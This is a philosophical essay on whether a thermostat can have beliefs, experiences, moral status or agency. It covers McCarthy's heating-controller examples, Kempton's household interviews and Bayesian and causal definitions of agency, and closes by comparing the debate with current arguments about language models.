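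On Searle's view, a person who is asleep still believes that the rent is due on Friday, because she could call it to mind. A thermostat can't call anything to mind, so none of its states could be a belief.

Many philosophers weren't convinced. According to Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Searle's only argument is that he can think of nothing but potential consciousness to distinguish original intentionality from the fake kind. That argument is weak if Millikan or Dretske can suggest something else, though Searle would object that the functions they appeal to are observer-relative. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether deeply unconscious processes count as mental. McCarthy couldn't dismiss the question so easily, because he chose to use the word "belief".

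In his review, Churchland attacks Searle's claim that conscious states can't be reduced to brain states. If Searle bases the claim on our knowing our conscious states, but not our brain states, by introspection, Churchland says, he commits a fallacy. John may know that aspirin relieves pain without knowing that acetylsalicylic acid does, even though they are the same substance. Searle answers that he means the subjective features themselves are different from objective ones, and Churchland replies that this assumes what Searle is trying to prove. Churchland may be right, but if consciousness turned out to be some process in the brain, we would still have to find out whether anything like it happens in a thermostat's metal strip.

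Robert Wilensky, an AI researcher, thought that most people resist describing machines in mental terms because of consciousness. He didn't much mind hearing that a computer "knows" something. "Believes" bothered him a little more, and love, rage and pain bothered him much more. Hoping and fearing are no more *about* things than knowing is, but they sound more like feelings. If Wilensky is right, people may reject the thermostat's belief because they imagine it as something the thermostat feels, which McCarthy never claimed.

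### Chalmers on being a thermostat

The philosopher David Chalmers took seriously the idea that a thermostat might feel something. His *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* discusses Lloyd's attempt to understand consciousness by studying very simple neural networks. Chalmers asks why anyone should stop at neural networks. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output, and we can easily interpret it as representing the temperature.

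He then looks for something that conscious experience requires and a thermostat lacks. It can't be the ability to report experiences, since dogs and cats probably have experiences they can't report. It probably isn't the ability to think about one's own experiences either, because a dog might see things without thinking about its seeing. Complexity as such can't be the answer, because it would matter only by making some further ability possible, and he finds it hard to say which one. The most essential features of processes such as colour vision seem to him to be that they discriminate between things and make the result available for controlling behaviour, and a thermostat does both. He imagines an injured creature that has lost every sensation except hot and cold, and suggests that a very simple system might have an experience as simple as that.

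Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), describes a thermostat with three states, one that leads to heating, one to cooling and one to no action. If experience occurs wherever information does, each state would come with its own simple experience. He compares these experiences to seeing only black, only white or only grey, and adds that even this comparison makes them sound too rich.

Chalmers's three states don't quite match McCarthy's three beliefs. Chalmers distinguishes states by what they make the system do, and the bimetal thermostat can only turn a heater on or off. By his method, it would have two possible experiences, one for each position of the contact. The heater is on at both reading 4 and reading 5 of the 20°C evening, so the thermostat would have the same experience at both, although McCarthy ascribes a different belief at each.

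Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved that thermostats are conscious. He says that an argument that leads to conscious thermostats either contains a deep insight or has gone terribly wrong, and he suspects a bit of both. His search shows how hard it is to name an ability that conscious systems have and thermostats lack. But we may not have found that ability yet, and if consciousness depends on the brain's biology, as Searle thinks, we won't find the difference by listing abilities.

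Chalmers himself stresses that nothing in such a system explains why it would feel like anything. Chalmers (1995) counts explaining how a system discriminates and reacts to stimuli among the "easy" problems of consciousness, which ordinary science can hope to solve. The hard problem is to explain why there is experience at all. We understand completely how a thermostat detects and responds to temperature, a rudimentary form of the same ability, but this doesn't help us decide whether it has experiences.

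### Belief, experience and moral status

McCarthy treats belief and experience as separate questions. None of his criteria for a good belief predicate involves how anything feels, so he can give the thermostat three beliefs without giving it any sensations. Searle holds that a thing that couldn't be conscious couldn't have beliefs, but not that being conscious is enough to have them. If the thermostat turned out to have experiences, as Chalmers suggests it might, Searle would lose one of his reasons for denying that it has beliefs. He still wouldn't have to accept that it has any, because an experience such as a flash of grey isn't about the room.

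This affects whether a thermostat could have moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake and not just its owner's. Searle can answer that it has none, because nothing could matter to it. McCarthy's description doesn't settle the question, because he ascribes a goal to the thermostat without asking whether it minds failing.

Many moral philosophers, starting with Jeremy Bentham, have thought that suffering is what matters morally. If they are right, people can accept all the beliefs and goals that McCarthy ascribes to thermostats without owing thermostats anything. Having a goal doesn't seem to be enough for moral status. If it were, we would owe help to a thermostat set to 20°C in a 17°C room, and we could give it either by heating the room or by turning the dial down to 17°C. It's hard to believe that either would be a kindness to the thermostat, and the obvious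 explanation is that it doesn't suffer.

Chalmers's suggestion matters more here because it concerns experience. But even a thermostat that felt something might not feel anything bad. His argument is about telling states apart, and a creature could tell "too cold" from "OK" without finding either unpleasant, just as people can look at a grey wall without minding that it's grey.

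## From the thermostat to systems that are hard to describe mechanically

McCarthy's own interest in the thermostat was more practical than moral. In his 1987 note, he claims that the simple thermostat is "continuous with" much more complex heating controls, which their users and even their designers will need mental terms to understand. He may mean only that mental terms gradually become more useful as controls get more complicated, or he may be making the stronger claim that an elaborate controller's beliefs are the same kind of thing as a thermostat's, just more numerous. His examples support the weaker claim much better.

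### Four machines, from a blanket to a computer

The electric blanket's leaflet tells the owner to put the control near the bed, somewhere neither hotter nor colder than the room. It warns that a control on a hot radiator will "think" the whole room is hot and make the bed too cold, while one on a window sill in a cold draught will "think" the whole room is cold and make the bed too hot. The word "think" explains why a hot radiator leads to a cold bed, which might otherwise be puzzling, because anyone who thought the room was hot would turn the blanket down. It also lets the owner predict what will happen if the control is beside a reading lamp, which the leaflet doesn't mention. The mechanical description, "the control measures the temperature where it stands, and heats the bed less when that is high", gives the same prediction. The mental wording saves the owner a little working out, and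 McCarthy himself says that most people don't need it.

McCarthy writes that when a stuck valve overheated his upstairs rooms, a controller "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't". (He says it was the downstairs controller, which may be a slip.) From this wording, his family could learn that the controller worked and that the fault was somewhere between it and the rooms. A plumber could say that the controller sent the signal and the valve didn't move, which is just as informative and also identifies the part to order. In his 1983 draft, McCarthy says we have to speak of "trying" when a machine may do something we can't predict but can later explain by its goal. His controller could stop the water in only one way, so the word was optional by this standard.

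Mental terms are more useful when McCarthy describes what his heating system lacked. It couldn't turn off the water, but he sees no reason to say it *knew* that it couldn't, and it had no way to report the problem or allow for it. The family dealt with the fault by switching everything off until the house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together, which the system was physically capable of doing itself. The plumber had to come once to find the fault and again with a new valve. McCarthy thought a cheap microcomputer could do better. He wanted a system that would know whether its actions had succeeded, report its failures and adapt to them. "It knows that the valve is stuck" would then distinguish the new system from the old one, whose valve could be stuck without the controller detecting it.

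In 1983 McCarthy imagined a controller that Honeywell might sell in ten or twenty years. It stores the temperature and humidity that each family member likes, and it detects who is in the room. If several people are there, it chooses a compromise based partly on who most recently had to put up with the wrong climate. Honeywell's psychologists may then add a formula for social rank, based on how loudly people speak. The details are in a technical appendix in small print, but someone in an uncomfortable room who hasn't read it can still think of the four explanations in the table. The explanations are McCarthy's, and the checks are examples of what a person might try next.

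| Explanation | A check it suggests |
|---|---|
| It's trying to do the right thing, but the valve is stuck. | Ask for a cooler room and feel whether the radiator changes. |
| It regards Grandpa as more important than me, and is keeping the room hot in case he comes in. | Tell it that Grandpa is away for the week. |
| It confuses me with Grandpa. | Have somebody else sit here instead. |
| It has forgotten what climate I like. | Tell it again. |

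A mechanical version of any of these explanations would have to mention sensors, stored profiles and a formula that the family has never seen. In McCarthy's 1987 version, someone warns a child that if she carries Grandpa's pipe into her room, the controller will think he came with her and make the room as warm as he likes it. From this, the child can guess that his hat might have the same effect, and that telling the controller he isn't there might correct the error. She may also guess wrongly, for instance that the controller will realize its mistake when it hears Grandpa coughing downstairs. Because the warning is in mental terms, she can draw on everything she knows about people who have been fooled, but only some of it applies to the controller.

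McCarthy's time-sharing system is a large program that divides one computer among many users. It may run for years while people who didn't write it keep making small changes. Suppose a user complains that it won't run his program. Perhaps it believes that he doesn't want to run, that he has just had a turn, that his quota is used up, or that his program needs something unavailable. McCarthy says that people can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little understanding of how the system works inside. For example, if a colleague's copy of the same program starts at once, the trouble probably isn't a missing resource. The mental wording here helps a professional whose job is to repair the system, rather than a child or a customer who hasn't read the manual.

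A sceptic can still replace "believes" with "has recorded". The time-sharing system has recorded that the quota is used up, and a record can be false and can affect what the system does. This replacement is harder to sustain for the Grandpa controller, which heats an empty room in case Grandpa comes in. To predict that from the controller's records, we also need to know what it uses them for, and "it does what it thinks will achieve its goals" is a short way to describe that use. McCarthy's examples therefore strongly support the view that we need to describe complicated controllers by what their states are about, instead of by their wires and voltages. The evidence that those states are beliefs is weaker, and the examples don't settle whether the simplest controller has any beliefs.

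### What householders think a thermostat does

McCarthy offers no data for his psychological claims about what customers and children will find helpful. The best-known evidence on how people understand thermostats comes from Willett Kempton's *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986). Kempton looked for the "folk theories" that people pick up from experience and from each other. He chose thermostats because hardly anyone studies them at school, yet many people adjust one more than once a day.

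Kempton used two sets of interviews in Michigan. Exploratory interviews with 30 households covered energy use in general, and eight detailed interviews with 12 people focused on comfort and thermostats. He also had automatic hourly records of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses over two years, but no interviews with the families who lived there.

He found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and turns the furnace on and off to keep it steady. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace produces, as a tap controls the flow of water. Someone who holds the valve theory will turn the dial well past the temperature she wants to try to warm a cold house faster. This doesn't work in an ordinary system, because the furnace produces heat at only one rate when it's on.

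Kempton's clearest example of a valve theorist was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties who compared the dial to a car's accelerator. Bill thought a house stays at an even temperature because its owner has found the setting at which the heat coming in equals the heat going out. He remembered his parents' furnace turning itself on and off at night, and during the interview he worked out that some thermostats might regulate themselves. Seven months later he told Kempton he had forgotten this idea and probably gone back to using the dial as before.

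Two of the 12 people held the full valve theory and at least three more held part of it. Kempton cites a study of 38 rural houses in Wales in which 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. Between 24% and 46% of 43 college students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, said they would turn the thermostat past the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand. He estimated from these small samples that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

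The New Jersey records fit both theories, but only loosely. In one house, people changed the setting mostly when they got up, went out, ate or went to bed. In another, the setting changed almost every hour that anyone was awake, and over two years it ranged from 61°F to 85°F. Kempton suggests that the second family held the valve theory, but he admits that they may instead have been arguing about the temperature.

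The valve theory is wrong about how a thermostat works, but it is often useful in practice. It implies that people should turn the dial up in colder weather, which helps in many houses because the outlying rooms get colder. It also correctly predicts that higher settings use more fuel, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. One woman's husband, who held the feedback theory, correctly understood the thermostat as a switch but wrongly insisted that turning the heating down at night saved nothing because the furnace had to warm everything up again in the morning. Kempton concludes that the two theories give householders about the same number of useful predictions.

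These results weaken the redundancy objection as a point about ordinary people. The objection depends on people already knowing the mechanism, but many owners are wrong about it. Bill would learn something new from "it will turn the furnace off when it thinks the room is warm enough", but he might still turn the dial up too far. A person asked to heat a room to 30°C instead of 20°C may well shovel coal faster. To see why a thermostat won't make the furnace heat faster, Bill also needs to know that the furnace has only one speed, which he can't learn from the thermostat's beliefs.

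Kempton's interviews hint that mental descriptions and a correct understanding go together. People who held the feedback theory said things like the thermostat "feeling it is too cold", from which Kempton inferred that they pictured it as a little person with a switch. If so, many of the people who had the mechanism roughly right were thinking of it in mental terms, while Bill, who had it wrong, was thinking of pedals and hydraulics. But Kempton based this inference on a few remarks, and he didn't test whether picturing a little person helps anybody. People may talk this way because they already understand feedback. To test this properly, researchers could give some owners the blanket leaflet as printed and others a version with "measures" instead of "thinks", then compare where the two groups set the control.

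Later work also suggests that the division into two theories is too simple. In *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, Revell and Stanton (2013) classified some people's ideas about thermostats under the feedback theory, but found others ambiguous. A "mental model" here is a person's idea of how a device works, which may or may not include the device having a mind. Some people thought of other heating controls as timers or simple switches. Revell and Stanton recommend studying how people understand all their heating controls together, which seems right, since a thermostat's behaviour is hard to understand without knowing what the furnace does.

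### Comparing the descriptions with Bayes' rule

We can ask which description a system's behaviour supports, rather than which one people prefer. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this question into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal and work out what would best achieve that goal. They accept that we can describe every physical system either way, and ask how much sense each description makes given what the system has done.

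They give "device" and "agent" a starting probability of one half each. Each category contains many particular descriptions, and in the most general version a description that takes *n* bits to write down gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves it. They then work out how probable the observed outputs are on each description, add up the weighted results in each category, and apply Bayes' rule:

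P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the probability that the agent descriptions jointly give to the observed outputs, and M_device is the same for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried a simplified version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle made each move based only on its last move and what was in front of it. Described as an agent, it was heading for one of the balloons, though it might sometimes make a wrong move. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured the device description by a factor of hundreds of millions. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured the agent description by about 900 to 1. The device description was also clearly favoured for a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall, even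 though such a triangle might seem to want to avoid walls.

The result can depend on which kinds of agents the calculation includes. One triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device description was better when the calculation included only agents with a fixed goal, but the agent description was much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. So a low probability of being an agent may only mean that the calculation left out the right kind of agent.

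"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" doesn't apply its calculation to a thermostat, but it discusses Dennett's view that a thermostat is the simplest artifact for which the intentional stance works. It places the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the mechanical description, "if the temperature is below the command, start heating", is about as simple as the intentional one, "make sure the temperature is close to the command". It contrasts the thermostat with the network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Like a thermostat, that network just reacts to its input, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

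The 20°C evening can show, with invented numbers, how a small difference in description length changes the probability that the thermostat is an agent. Suppose the device description is the switching rule, on at 19°C and off at 21°C, with no change in between. The agent description is that the thermostat wants the room within a degree of 20°C and leaves the heater alone while it is. Both predict the heater's state correctly at all eight readings, so the readings give no reason to prefer either, and neither would a thousand more evenings like this one. If the rule takes 40 bits to write and the goal takes 42, the rule starts with four times the weight, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one in five. If someone finds a way to state the goal in 39 bits, the probability rises to two in three.

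### A second heater and a blocked valve

The two descriptions lead to different predictions when there is more than one way to warm the room. Suppose the control box is wired to an electric heater as well as the radiator, and the radiator is cheaper to run. A box that wants a warm room at the lowest cost will use the electric heater only when it has to. Now suppose the radiator's valve jams shut.

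| Situation | Switching rule predicts | Goal predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 19.0°C, falling, valve working | radiator on, electric heater off | radiator on, electric heater off |
| 21.0°C, rising, valve working | both off | both off |
| 18.0°C, falling, valve jammed shut | signal to the radiator, electric heater off | electric heater on |

Suppose each description assigns a 90% probability to its own prediction about the electric heater, and the valve jams on three separate evenings. If the heater stays off every time, the evidence favours the switching rule by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, and if it comes on every time, the evidence favours the goal description by the same amount. In either case, the two-bit difference in length hardly matters. The original eight readings could not have shown which kind of box was on the wall, although opening the box might have.

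Someone who describes the thermostat by its goal can still explain why the electric heater stayed off by saying that the box doesn't know the radiator is cold. Someone who describes it by its switching rule can explain why the heater came on by adding a clause: if the room stays below 18.5°C for half an hour, start the electric heater. Either addition lets that description explain the behavior as well as the other does, but makes it longer.

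Ten devices that may each be working or broken give 1,024 combinations, so a rule that treats each combination separately needs 1,024 clauses. The mental description needs one goal, the running cost of each device and ten beliefs about which devices work. A much shorter rule could be "turn on the cheapest device that will warm the room". But that rule already picks out actions by their results, so there isn't much left for the two sides to disagree about except the word "wants". The advantage of the mental description grows gradually with the number of things that can go wrong, which is the best argument for the modest reading of McCarthy's continuity claim.

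Orseau and colleagues point out that this advantage is limited, because a long enough device description can include a program that works out what any agent would do. If we ignore computing time, the device description of an agent therefore never needs to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of that program. They suggest also penalizing descriptions that take a long time to compute, which makes the limit much weaker. Their suggestion resembles McCarthy's point about simulations that run a billion times too slowly, since in both cases the mental description is valuable partly because it saves calculation.

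### Would the thermostat adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that it is a mistake to look only at what a system actually does. For example, the behaviour of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe looks ideal for reducing the flow of water. They also object that the Bayesian comparison works poorly when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because a description in terms of a goal can't be much shorter than a list of what the system does. This objection applies to the thermostat, which has only a few possible behaviours.

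"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. Going right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and going left gets it 30% of the time. Given enough trials to learn, the mouse will start going left if somebody usually puts the cheese there instead, or if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The rock, in contrast, won't change its behavior if the pipe gets wider.

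Kenton and colleagues imagine that somebody alters a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. When the room drops to 19°C, the contact closes and stays closed while the room keeps getting colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, and say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from such a process. Dretske reached a similar conclusion when he credited the designer with the wiring.

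The control box fails this test even with the backup clause. If somebody replaces the electric heater with an air conditioner, the box will turn it on and make the room colder. A box that tried each device, checked whether the room got warmer, and remembered the result would do better. That is close to the system McCarthy wanted after his plumber's second visit, one that knows whether its actions succeed and adapts when they don't. The test shows a difference between the fixed thermostat and McCarthy's improved one that is easy to miss if we think only of a gradual increase in complexity.

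But it tests for agency rather than belief. To pass, a system needs something like an expectation about what its actions will do, and McCarthy never gave his thermostat one. He could accept the result and still say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold. He would find it harder to maintain that it acts *because* it thinks this will make the room OK, since it sends the same message whether or not the message helps.

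### Why behaviour alone may not settle it

McGregor and colleagues object to the Bayesian approach for a different reason. They have proved that any system's behaviour fits some set of goals and beliefs, however trivial. They call one of their results a "no-go theorem" because it rules out identifying agents just by finding a goal that their behaviour serves perfectly. They also regard a mechanism and a set of goals and beliefs as two kinds of explanation of the same behaviour rather than rival hypotheses, so the evidence may not favour either one. Orseau and colleagues could reply that they measure how well each description works, and that a goal like "do exactly what I do" is at least as long as the switching rule.

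Requiring the beliefs to change sensibly doesn't exclude much either. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that if a system's behaviour is the best possible for some goal and beliefs, then after each new input its behaviour is still the best possible for an updated version of the same goal and beliefs. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must reason as if it hadn't succeeded yet. Its goal is to succeed at least once, so what it does now matters only if it hasn't already succeeded. This result can fail for systems with limited memory, but for ideal systems it means that two of McCarthy's criteria, reasonable change and action that serves the goals, can always be met. Any limit on which of these systems count as having beliefs must then come almost entirely from his preference for economy.

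In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use the thermostat to argue that we can't measure a system's agency without first deciding where the system ends, which causes to consider, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting. If any goal counts, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C. Whether a thermostat adapts depends on whether we look at its output, which changes with the temperature, or its rule, which never changes. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow looked at the output and found purpose, while Kenton and colleagues look at the rule and don't find an agent, even though they can agree on everything the thermostat does.

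Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They admit that we might choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains, as Dennett would, and some frames are clearly worse than others for finding a stuck valve. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2025 paper that reaches a similar conclusion, argues that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. But this fit is still a fact about the system, since the observer doesn't decide whether the electric heater comes on during all three blocked-valve evenings.

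*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) returns to judging agency by a system's internal processes. It argues that behaviour is an inadequate guide because circumstances can hide what a system is able to do, as when the best poker player loses through bad luck. According to the paper, the thermostat is not a true agent because it has no internal process for considering alternatives and "merely reacts". This agrees with most people's intuitions and would explain why the fixed thermostat fails when someone alters the heater. But by this standard AlphaGo's move-proposing network merely reacts too, even though assuming that it wants to win is by far the easiest way to predict its play.

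### The same argument about language models

McGregor and colleagues think current disputes over whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are agents echo the old disagreement about thermostats. They don't take a side, but they think a theory of agency should cover thermostats and explain how their behaviour resembles an agent's, even if sceptics are right that thermostats aren't true agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes the thermostat as a "delegated system" instead of an agent, because it holds a set temperature but only compares it with the current one. It gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback, since it senses the effect of its own switching, but none for deciding when to act, since its trigger is fixed. It applies the same analysis to the software that lets language models carry out tasks, and notes that this software starts work in response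 to a prompt, a task or a schedule.

These works are about agency, so they bear on belief only indirectly. Kenton and colleagues' test suggests one connection. They say that most systems trained by trial and error are like the thermostat once training stops, because their way of acting is then fixed. A language model is harder to classify. Its weights are usually fixed too, but if a user tells it that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it can stop using the command without any retraining. A thermostat can't adjust in this way if its heater is replaced with a cooler. We therefore have a better reason to say that the model has something like a belief about what its actions do than to say the same of the thermostat, though Searle would say that we are still describing only the model's behaviour.
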